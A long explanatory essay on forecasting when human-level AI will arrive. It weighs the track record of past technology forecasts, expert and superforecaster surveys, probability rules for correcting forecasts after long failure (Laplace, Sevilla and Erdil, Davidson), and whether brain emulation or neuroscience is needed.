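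The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for eight-hour tasks. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses a doubling time of seven months for this measure. At that rate, eight-hour tasks would arrive in about ten months, in early 2027. The 2030 date therefore makes sense only if the experts expect progress to slow sharply.

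People who follow AI closely have done better on some short-range questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a public forecasting exercise for 2025 got benchmark scores about right, underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, also praises two analysts, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 were very accurate except that they also underestimated revenue. Matthews is admitting a mistake, since he once dismissed worries about advanced AI, but he now works for a funder in that field and picked his examples after seeing which forecasts had succeeded.

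### Forecasts that were still too early

Some well-known recent forecasts repeat the old error. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none that year. In June 2025 the company began carrying paying passengers in a small number of cars, each with a safety monitor. Even if that counts as success, it took 6.2 years instead of the forecast 1.7, a slip factor of 3.6, which is slightly worse than Simon's 3.3.

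Musk was more wrong about scale than about the technology. Waymo, a rival company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Expanding from one suburb to a million cars takes maps, permits, factories and safe behaviour in rare situations, none of which a good demonstration provides. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023 gave a later date for automated truck driving than those surveyed in 2016.

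The best-known recent scenario has been early by a smaller factor. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later changed this to "more like 75%".

A constant pace of 65% implies a slip factor of 1 / 0.65 = 1.54, and 75% implies 1.33. An event the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would then happen between November 2028 and May 2029. This correction is less reliable for the later part of the scenario, where AI systems speed up AI research, because we can't tell from the 2025 results how large that effect will be. The scenario also isn't quite a forecast, since Kokotajlo's own median date at publication was 2028.

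AI executives have given earlier dates than almost anyone else. In late 2024 Musk predicted an AI system more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts. That date has passed, and most researchers don't think AI has met even a lower standard yet. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". His forecast runs until the end of 2027.

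### From benchmarks to human-level AI

Panels that underestimate benchmark scores may still predict the arrival of human-level AI correctly, or even too early. Benchmarks use a fixed kind of question with checkable answers, so developers can train models on similar questions and measure every improvement. Many jobs can't be scored this way. A manager may not learn for years whether a decision was good, and a nurse's tasks depend on what happens during the shift.

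As with computer chess, success on such a test may not carry over to other work. Today's language models are far more general than Deep Blue, so their successes are better evidence of progress toward human-level AI than a chess victory was. But those successes still mainly show progress on tasks that people know how to score.

Human-level AI also requires many abilities, so it can't arrive before the slowest of them. AI did better than the 2016 survey forecast at writing and programming, and worse at games and robotics. Suppose a machine needs ten abilities, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If a single breakthrough would deliver them all, the chance is 50%. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, since ChatGPT reached five milestones at once but couldn't fold laundry. A forecaster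 could therefore be right on average about each ability and still expect human-level AI much too early.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, writes in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that, in his experience, the public misreads rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's job. His team studies what matters besides benchmark scores when organizations use AI. This is a strong objection to early dates for mass unemployment but a weaker one to early dates for human-level AI, which doesn't depend on whether anyone uses it.

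The benchmark results also cover only a few years. Rethink Priorities found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. Fye and colleagues found that the accuracy of older technology forecasts dropped sharply beyond ten years, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. The short-range scores are evidence against the idea that everyone who forecasts AI is still too optimistic, but they don't show whether 2042 is too early for human-level AI.

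### Current dates

The most careful recent estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost at most five times as much as the human labor. Panelists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

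Newspapers tend to quote the experts' median year, which is 2050, but that date has a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and gave the year 2050 on the assumption that it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition:

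| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, though this is approximate because it treats the medians as if one person had given them all. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

Other current dates range from next year to the end of the century, partly because forecasters have different machines in mind:

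| Who | What they expect | Central date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic | AI as good as the best expert in almost every field | about the end of 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, corrected for its pace in 2025 | AI that overtakes people | late 2028 to mid-2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | a "general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Researchers surveyed in December 2024 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
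| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Researchers surveyed in December 2024 | machines able to do every occupation | 2098 |

Lin stressed that the forecast was his own, not Anthropic's, according to The Free Press Journal's *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable*. He also wants AI companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain his early date.

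The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and 22% said that AGI, defined as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, but 52% said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18% of the respondents must have held both views. The poll is small, and its definition is much less demanding than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

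In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of such claims, disputed that Astra was AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, doesn't consider large language models a viable route to human-level intelligence, the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that month. His claim is about a method rather than a date, so he could be right even if somebody builds human-level AI soon by other means.

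## Calculating how far past failures should move a forecast

Suppose somebody says in 2026 that human-level AI is ten years away. Anyone who knows how past forecasts turned out will want to correct that date, and there are several formulas for doing so. They give a chance of human-level AI by 2036 anywhere from about 3% to 66%. The results differ mainly because the formulas make different assumptions about the seventy years since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, during which nobody has built such a machine.

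### Multiplying by a slip factor

The simplest correction assumes that the new forecast will be late by the same factor as an old one:

corrected wait = forecast wait × slip factor

| Old forecast or goal | Slip factor | Ten years from 2026 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 4.0 | 40 years, or 2066 |
| Von Braun: people on Mars | at least 4.4 | at least 44 years, or 2070 |
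| Bhabha: fusion good enough for a power station | at least 3.55 | at least 35.5 years, or 2062 |
| Kennedy: people on the Moon | 0.95 | 9.5 years, or 2036 |

The usual way to average factors is to take their geometric mean (multiply the four together and take the fourth root). Here it is about 2.8, which moves the date to 2054. But Wilbur Wright's pessimistic forecast for powered flight had a slip factor of 0.04. Adding it to the list lowers the average to 1.2, which moves the date to 2038. We can't use a hand-picked list to set the multiplier, because one anecdote can change the answer by sixteen years.

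Von Braun's date doesn't belong on the list, because it depended on a budget that NASA never got. The factors marked "at least" will keep rising until the events happen.

Forecasters also risk correcting twice. One who privately thinks "five years" may remember Simon and say "ten" to be safe. Doubling that again would repeat the mistake of the observers in the student experiments, who allowed too much for other people's delays.

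Reference-class forecasting is a more careful version of the same correction. A reference class is the group of past cases whose outcomes we use to judge a new one. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar projects by a rule that ignores how late they were, and keep the unfinished ones.
2. Work out what share of them finished within each multiple of the predicted time.
3. Apply those shares to the new forecast, then adjust for anything that sets the new project apart.

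Suppose a class contains twenty projects. Four finished on time or early, a total of ten finished within 1.6 times the predicted wait, and a total of sixteen finished within 3 times. The other four are still unfinished after more than 3 times the wait. A new project forecast to take ten years then has a 20% chance of finishing within ten years, 50% within 16 and 80% within 30. This moves the middle of the forecast six years later and gives it a range. We can count the unfinished projects because we only need to know that they have taken more than 3 times as long as planned.

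The numbers in that example are invented, because nobody has such a class for human-level AI. There have been many large engineering projects, but their builders mostly knew what to build. Attempts at something as ambitious and poorly understood as human-level AI are rare. The Space Shuttle and the space station each took about twice as long as planned, so doubling is a reasonable guess for the engineering part of an AI project. Doubling would turn ten years into twenty, but two projects from one agency are a weak basis for a multiplier, and they don't show how much time to add for missing discoveries.

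### Empty drawers

Besides applying a slip factor to a finished forecast, we can ask how a reasonable person's own probabilities should change as years pass without the event. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with a puzzle about a lost letter. Your assistant puts your letters in your desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. If the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing.

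Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* has a neat way to solve it. Each real drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter, so we can treat the remaining 20% as two imaginary drawers that are locked. That makes ten equally likely places. After i empty drawers, 10 − i places are left, and 8 − i of them are in the desk:

chance that the letter is in the desk = (8 − i) / (10 − i)

chance that it is in the next drawer = 1 / (10 − i)

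| Empty drawers | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

As you open drawers and find nothing, you should grow less confident that the desk holds what you're looking for, but more confident that the next drawer does. Waiting works the same way. Falk and colleagues describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might phone between ten and eleven. The geneticist was putting flies to sleep with ether, and an interruption would let them wake up and escape. By half past ten, he was right to think it less likely that the dean would call at all, and also right to be more nervous about starting the next bottle.

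The puzzle fits AI if we replace the drawers with decades. Someone in 1956 might have been 80% sure that human-level AI would arrive within eighty years and thought each decade equally likely. Seven decades have passed without it. This person should now give it a 33% chance of arriving by 2036, up from the 10% they originally gave each decade. The chance that it will arrive after 2036 or never has also risen, from 20% to 67%.

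The weakness of this calculation is that it requires knowing how long a period to spread the probability over. If the same person had spread the 80% over 160 years, the chance for the next decade would now be 1 in 13, or 7.7%. Seven decades without success had a 65% chance under the longer spread and a 30% chance under the shorter one, so they are some evidence for the longer spread. Someone who gave the two spreads equal weight in 1956 would now put 68% on the longer one and give the next decade a 16% chance, about twice the 7.5% they would have given the first decade.

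A forecaster who starts out certain loses this protection. In one of the stories that Falk and colleagues discuss, Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each bust that breaks without revealing it makes him more hopeful about the next. Likewise, a forecaster who was certain in 1956 that AI would arrive within eighty years would have to be certain today that it will arrive by 2036.

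### Always 25 years away

A radioactive atom has no last drawer. An atom of promethium-145 has a half-life of about 17.7 years, so it will last another 17.7 / ln 2 = 25.5 years on average. An atom that has already lasted a century has the same 25.5 years ahead of it, because atoms don't age:

P(longer than t years) = e^(−t / 25.5)

A physicist who says every year that the atom is about 25 years from decaying is right every time, even though the expected date moves a year later each year. A drift of 1, like the one Muehlhauser saw in the AI predictions, therefore does not by itself show that forecasters were making a mistake.

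But the physicist knows the decay rate from measuring enormous numbers of other atoms, and AI forecasters have nothing comparable. If they are unsure of the rate, a long wait should make them think it is lower. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thought the average wait for human-level AI was equally likely to be 25 years (the fast case) or 200 years (the slow case). The chance of seventy years passing without human-level AI is e^(−70/25), or 6%, in the fast case and e^(−70/200), or 70%, in the slow case. The forecaster should now give the fast case a weight of only 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8%. The forecaster's estimate of the chance of human-level AI within the next ten years should therefore fall from 19% in 1956 to 7% now.

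Anyone who has kept forecasting "25 years" since 1956 must therefore have been sure of the rate from the start or have seen enough progress to offset the long wait. Progress is a good reason to keep the same forecast, but a forecaster who relies on it should be able to say what that progress was.

### As long again

Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist, has worked on fusion for about sixty years. In *Fusion power's future*, a 2022 letter to *Physics Today*, he recalls that, unlike in the old joke, the promised wait for a reactor always matched the age of the research. After the first ten years, the wait was another ten; after the first twenty, it was another twenty, and so on. He thought a commercially viable reactor could now be more than 50 years away.

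If Turchi is right, the expected date has a drift of 2, meaning it moves back two years for each year that passes, because the wait also grows by a year. The remarks that Takeda and colleagues collected don't fit this. On their curve, a demonstration plant was about 19 years away in 1992 and 18 years away in 2022, when fusion research was roughly 40 and 70 years old. Turchi was writing about commercial plants and from memory, so his letter is weak evidence of what people predicted. It is more useful as a rule for what they should have predicted.

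Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive a probability from the same idea. If a years have passed without the event, then:

P(longer than t more years) = a / (a + t)

They derived the formula above by repairing Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1 / (N + 2) after N failures in a row. The answer from Laplace's rule depends on what someone chooses to count as a trial. In their example, two seismologists have ten years of records without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives another quiet decade a chance of 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2, which is what the formula gives when t equals a.

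For human-level AI, a is 70 if we count from 1956:

chance within ten years = 10 / (70 + 10) = 12.5%

The median date is 2096, seventy years from now. The chance reaches 10% in 2034 and 90% in 2656, so the middle 80% of the range covers more than six centuries. Under this rule, a long history of failure moves the forecast later and makes its range far wider.

The ten-year chance depends heavily on the starting year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, considers several. One is about 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and starting then raises the chance to 10/36, or 28%. Another is about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, and starting then lowers the chance to 10/386, or 2.6%.

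Davidson also objects to the reasoning itself. Someone who applied it to a month-old building would expect the building to last no more than another month, although most buildings last for decades. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their rule works badly when we have good reason to expect a long wait and haven't been watching for long.

Turchi's own counterexample is electric rocket propulsion, which engineers used to say was 30 years away and always would be. Hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He thinks it succeeded because its developers could build and test new versions quickly, whereas a useful fusion experiment is usually too large and expensive for that. He works for a fusion start-up and argues that smaller, cheaper designs offer hope. AI developers can train and test a new system within months, so in this respect AI is closer to electric propulsion than to fusion.

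### Counting effort instead of years

Years may be the wrong unit. A few dozen people worked on AI in the late 1950s, so a year of research then contained far less work than a year does now. We can apply the same rule to the total work done so far. If that total doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over the next t years, and the rule becomes:

P(longer than t more years) = 1 / 2^(t/d)

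The median wait is now d years, however long people have been trying, as it would be for the radioactive atom if its half-life were d. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a similar argument about the people who wonder when AI will come. If their number grows exponentially, half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling period before AI arrives.

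Davidson cites a count in which peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over twenty years. If total effort grows at that rate, d is 6.4 years and the chance of human-level AI by 2036 is 66%.

That figure is far too confident. If effort had grown at the same rate since 1956, the formula would have given a 66% chance in every decade, and seven failures in a row would have had a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Effort also can't keep doubling forever. Once it levels off, each further doubling of the total takes longer than the last, and the median wait grows again.

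### Davidson's prior

Davidson designed his own method to fix the early overconfidence of these rules. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only two things each year, how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson calls the probability that this person should give to AGI by 2036 a "semi-informative prior". A prior is a probability assigned before looking at more specific evidence.

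Laplace's rule gives the isolated person a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Davidson therefore chooses the chance for the first year separately. After n failed years, the chance for the next one is:

chance of success = 1 / (γ + n/α)

Here 1/γ is the chance of success in the first year, and α sets how firmly the forecaster holds that estimate. If the estimate is 1 in 100, a century of failure lowers it to 1 in 200 when α is 1, to 1 in 1,100 when α is 0.1, and only to 1 in 110 when α is 10. Davidson finds the reaction too strong when α is 0.1 and too weak when α is 10, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

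When α is 1, the formula has a simple connection with Turchi's rule. Let m be the median wait, in years, that the forecaster expected at the start, which equals γ − 1. After a years of failure:

chance within t more years = t / (a + m + t)

Turchi's rule is the case where m is zero, meaning that the forecaster expected no wait at all. This explains why it goes wrong for a new building. The table shows what seventy years of failure should do to people who began with different expectations:

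| Median wait expected in 1956 | Ten-year chance in 1956 | Ten-year chance in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 33% | 10% |
| 50 years | 17% | 7.7% |
| 100 years | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| 300 years | 3.2% | 2.6% |

Someone as hopeful as Simon should have cut the ten-year chance by more than two-thirds, but someone who expected AGI to take three centuries has hardly any reason to change their forecast, since they already expected seventy years to pass without it. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is a good argument against being confident of an early date, but not for thinking AGI by 2036 is very unlikely. A forecast much below 5% has to rest mostly on a belief, held before research began, that the problem would take centuries.

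The result therefore depends on the chance for the first year, which Davidson chooses using reference classes. He thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because he picked successes, he lowers the estimate and suggests 1 in 300 as a cautious figure and 1 in 50 as an optimistic one. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that the chance should be below 1 in 130. Mathematicians have resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year, but this class is the least relevant, although it has the best data. He settles on about 1 in 300 and says that all of these arguments are fairly weak.

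With that estimate, AGI had a 4% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. Davidson also repeats the calculation with effort in place of years. The chance is 8% if each 1% increase in total research counts as a trial, and about 15% if each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system does. The 15% is partly due to the weight he gives to a later starting year. He combines all three calculations, allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He calculates that the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025. By his definition it hadn't, so the 4.6% figure now applies.

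A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* says that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. A contributor to *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objects that such rules treat every trial alike, even though improving technology presumably makes success more likely each year.

Davidson partly answers the second objection. He tested a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that success is almost impossible at first. After about fifty years, its yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simple model's, because neither model includes any information about how many steps remain. The first objection is harder to answer, but it matters less if we treat the formula as describing a very wide range of possible waits. A more serious problem is that the isolated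 person has never seen a modern AI system. Davidson admits that some people will consider evidence from these systems the most important we have.

### Putting the recent evidence back

The formula can also show how much recent AI progress would have to count for in order to justify a current forecast. It is easier to do this with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the simple version of Davidson's formula, the odds of human-level AI within t years are t / (a + m). New evidence multiplies them:

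new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength is the number of times likelier today's AI systems would be if the machine is going to arrive by the stated date than if it isn't. Dividing a forecaster's odds by the old odds gives the strength that the forecast requires:

| Current forecast | Strength needed, starting from Turchi's rule | Strength needed, starting from Davidson's 1 in 300 |
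| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert panel: 20% by the end of 2039 | 1.3 | 7 |
| Surveyed researchers: 50% by 2042 | 4.4 | 23 |
| Metaculus: 50% by October 2032 | 12 | 62 |

(The three groups have somewhat different machines in mind, so small differences between the rows mean little.)

A reader can judge the researchers' date of 2042 by asking how surprising the programs of 2026 would be if human-level AI were still missing in 2042. Those programs could hold conversations, write software and pass professional exams. To accept the date, someone who started from 1 in 300 would need to find these abilities 23 times as surprising in a world without human-level AI by 2042 as in a world with it. That ratio isn't absurd, because the programs can do so many different things. But Simon was also impressed by the programs of 1957, and they turned out to be almost no evidence that human-level AI was near.

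### Later, wider or neither

Past failures are a reason to forecast a later date if a check of earlier dates from the same forecaster or method shows that they were usually too early. For example, events in 2025 ran behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, so it makes sense to move its remaining dates later too. A forecaster who has said "20 years" for decades and can't name any progress that would offset the delay should also give a later date.

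The record doesn't support correcting the short-range forecasts in the 2016 survey of researchers, because forecasts of longer waits would have scored worse. We also shouldn't move a forecast because an older one failed for lack of money, unless the new project needs money that it doesn't have. Someone who expected in 1956 to wait for centuries has little to correct either.

We don't know which past cases to learn from when making long-range forecasts of human-level AI, so we should widen the range of dates. The formulas in this section use the same seventy years of failure but give very different chances for 2036. Moving the whole range later by a single multiplier would hide that difference and remove early dates that none of the calculations rules out. A planner who hears "ten years" should therefore keep 2036 as a real possibility and extend the range to the end of the century or beyond.

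## Deciding whether human-level AI requires understanding the brain

The formulas for correcting a forecast use dates, effort and past failures, but no facts about the brain. Many people think the brain should count for more than any of these, because neuroscientists can't yet explain how it produces thought. Their argument has three steps:

1. Nobody knows how neurons produce thought.
2. Nobody can build human-level AI without knowing that.
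3. So human-level AI is a long way off, or nobody can say when it will arrive.

Hardly anyone disputes that neuroscientists understand the brain poorly, but people disagree about whether engineers need to understand it to build human-level AI. If they don't, our ignorance of the brain is very weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Even if they do, that ignorance implies that human-level AI is a long way off only if neuroscientists won't resolve it soon.

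What an engineer would have to know also depends on the approach. Copying a particular brain requires knowing its wiring and how its parts behave, but not why the whole thing thinks. Designing a thinking machine from scratch might require an explanation of why brains think but no wiring diagram, or it might require neither.

### What the early researchers expected

A history that Muehlhauser quotes describes AI researchers in the 1950s wondering how to make a machine think like a human if they didn't know how humans think. Most of them saw this as a minor problem they would overcome within a few years. So the optimists seem to have accepted that they needed to understand human thinking, and expected to understand it soon.

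Claude Shannon was less hopeful in 1961. He agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain exactly, because a computer can carry out any procedure that someone can describe in full. But nobody could describe the brain's circuits in detail, or even say how its individual components worked. He also warned that a machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another.

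Shannon guessed that a machine good at recognizing patterns would spread each function over many components, so that nobody could say what a single transistor was for. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent. Today's neural networks fit his description well, and their designers avoided much of the difficulty by letting a training program set the billions of connection strengths.

In 1963 he compared formal logic, rules of thumb and artificial neurons as ways of imitating thought. He expected remarkable advances from rules of thumb within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from artificial neurons in that time without "a genuine break-through in our knowledge of neurophysiology". The largest artificial networks had a few thousand neurons, while he estimated that the brain had ten billion (it has about 86 billion). He wrote that even with ten billion artificial neurons,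 nobody would have known how to connect them.

Shannon was right about the next twenty years. Neural networks didn't clearly beat other methods of recognizing objects in photographs until 2012, almost half a century after he wrote. By then engineers had fast computers, more than a million labelled pictures and a good training method. They had borrowed part of the networks' layout from experiments around 1960 on cats' vision, but neuroscientists still hadn't explained how the brain learns. The approach therefore succeeded without the breakthrough that Shannon thought could make it succeed early.

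### How much of a brain researchers can copy

The most direct test of what scientists know about a brain is whether they can build a working copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

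The table combines their findings with neuron counts from State of Brain Emulation's *Research Report* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Activity recorded at one time | What models do so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete since 1986 | about half the neurons | crawl and respond to a few sensations |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | about 80% of the brain | reproduce some circuits and reflexes |
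| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain since 2024 | tens of thousands of neurons | predict neurons' roles in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | about a million neurons | proof of concept only |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | tiny samples from patients | proof of concept only |

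The worm is the most discouraging case. Biologists mapped the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986, as The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts, and have made about ten more maps since. Forty years later, nobody can simulate everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in about 2011, has simulated a worm that crawls but can't yet follow a chemical trail or learn. A model from 2024 adds basic sensing and a realistic zigzag movement.

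A wiring map isn't enough because it doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers have measured the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores that carry current into and out of a cell), so modellers must borrow figures from other animals. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe an experiment on 23,433 pairs of neurons that used light to activate one neuron in each pair and measured the other's response. The signals often differed from what researchers would expect from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they aren't connected to.

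The fruit fly is more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a very simple model of its whole brain, which Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains:

1. Every neuron follows the same rule: it adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold.
2. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses (contact points) between the two neurons, with a plus sign if the connection excites and a minus sign if it inhibits.
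3. The researchers multiply all these strengths by a single constant, which they found by trial and error.

When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding. The model ignores most of the chemistry and nearly all the differences between cells, so its success suggests that some behaviour depends mainly on wiring. Mineault cautions that wiring explains more in a fly than in a mammal, whose cortex relies more on learning, so the same approach may work less well on a mouse or a person.

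In March 2026 Shiu's company, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected this kind of model to a simulated fly's body. The fly walks, feeds and grooms itself. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), a few of the model's neurons control turning, forward speed and feeding, so other software must turn those commands into movements of the body's 87 joints. The visual system is a separate, unfinished model. The article also calls the system a biological brain running in silicon, which is a bolder claim than its description of these parts. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released the brain model but not the new part, its connection to the body.

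In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a larger map, covering the complete central nervous system of a male fly. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the count as about 166,700 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body, which should make a simulated fly more realistic. Within days, people were posting videos of the fly's brain playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could check didn't run the whole way from sensation to movement. One simulated fly had learned a single track of a rhythm game and hardly used its eyes.

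Mammals are much further off. The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* notes that people had long thought even this impossible. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 for the zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. A summary sheet from State of Brain Emulation (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the cost of mapping a human brain to $86 billion.

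A biological neuron is also more complicated than an artificial one, which adds up its inputs and applies a simple function. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed five to eight layers of artificial neurons to match the model's output to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Their result makes brain emulation look harder, but a machine might be able to think without reproducing neurons this precisely.

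### Ten years to a human brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, claimed in 2009 that "we can do it in 10 years", referring to building a human brain. His Blue Brain Project was already simulating small pieces of rat cortex. John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, objected that neuroscientists didn't know "what to include in a simulation and what to leave out". He also quoted Markram dismissing a rival's simulated "cat brain" as less complex than an ant's, and thought the same criticism applied to Markram's own work.

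Nobody had simulated a working human brain by 2019, or by 2026, so the slip factor is at least 17/10 = 1.7. Markram can't blame the delay entirely on funding. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its largest research programs, and it received about 600 million euros over the next ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest in 2014, partly because they thought simulating the whole brain was premature, and Markram soon lost control of the project. It ended in 2023 with brain atlases and useful software, but no simulated human brain. Counting from 2013, when the large budget began, the slip factor is still at least 13/10 = 1.3.

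Horgan's objection has held up better than Markram's forecast. Fifteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter as an unresolved question.

Eon has set a similar target, a mouse brain within two years of its fly brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. If the microscopes had started on the day of Eon's announcement, they would finish in 2031, three years after Eon's deadline. Faster microscopes could shorten this, but researchers would still have to trace the neurons and work out how they behave.

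Markram's missed date is good evidence about brain emulation but weak evidence about human-level AI in general, because no leading AI company is trying to copy a brain neuron by neuron.

### Paul Allen's complexity brake

The best-known argument that ignorance of the brain will delay AI comes from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who also paid for a large brain-research institute. In 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning. Faster computers aren't enough, because a machine also needs the right software, and there are only three ways to get it:

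- understand the brain scientifically
- duplicate a brain
- create something equivalent from scratch

Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045, mainly because of what he called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to take the next step. Allen and Greaves wrote that evolution has individually refined every circuit in the brain, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors (reprinted in Kling, *The Complexity Brake*).

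One reply, made by Cannon (2011) in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, is that scanning technology lets engineers simulate systems they don't understand. Allen had already answered that even a good scan is useless to someone who doesn't know how the scanned parts behave. Research on the worm supports Allen's point. Biologists have had its full wiring for forty years, but modellers still lack facts they need about its parts.

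Allen was attacking Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2045, and Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) that Allen didn't seem to have read his book. AI Impacts makes the more useful criticism that Allen offered no measure of how fast brain science or AI was progressing, or of how far either had to go. Without such measures, we can't conclude from slow progress that the goal is more than 34 years away.

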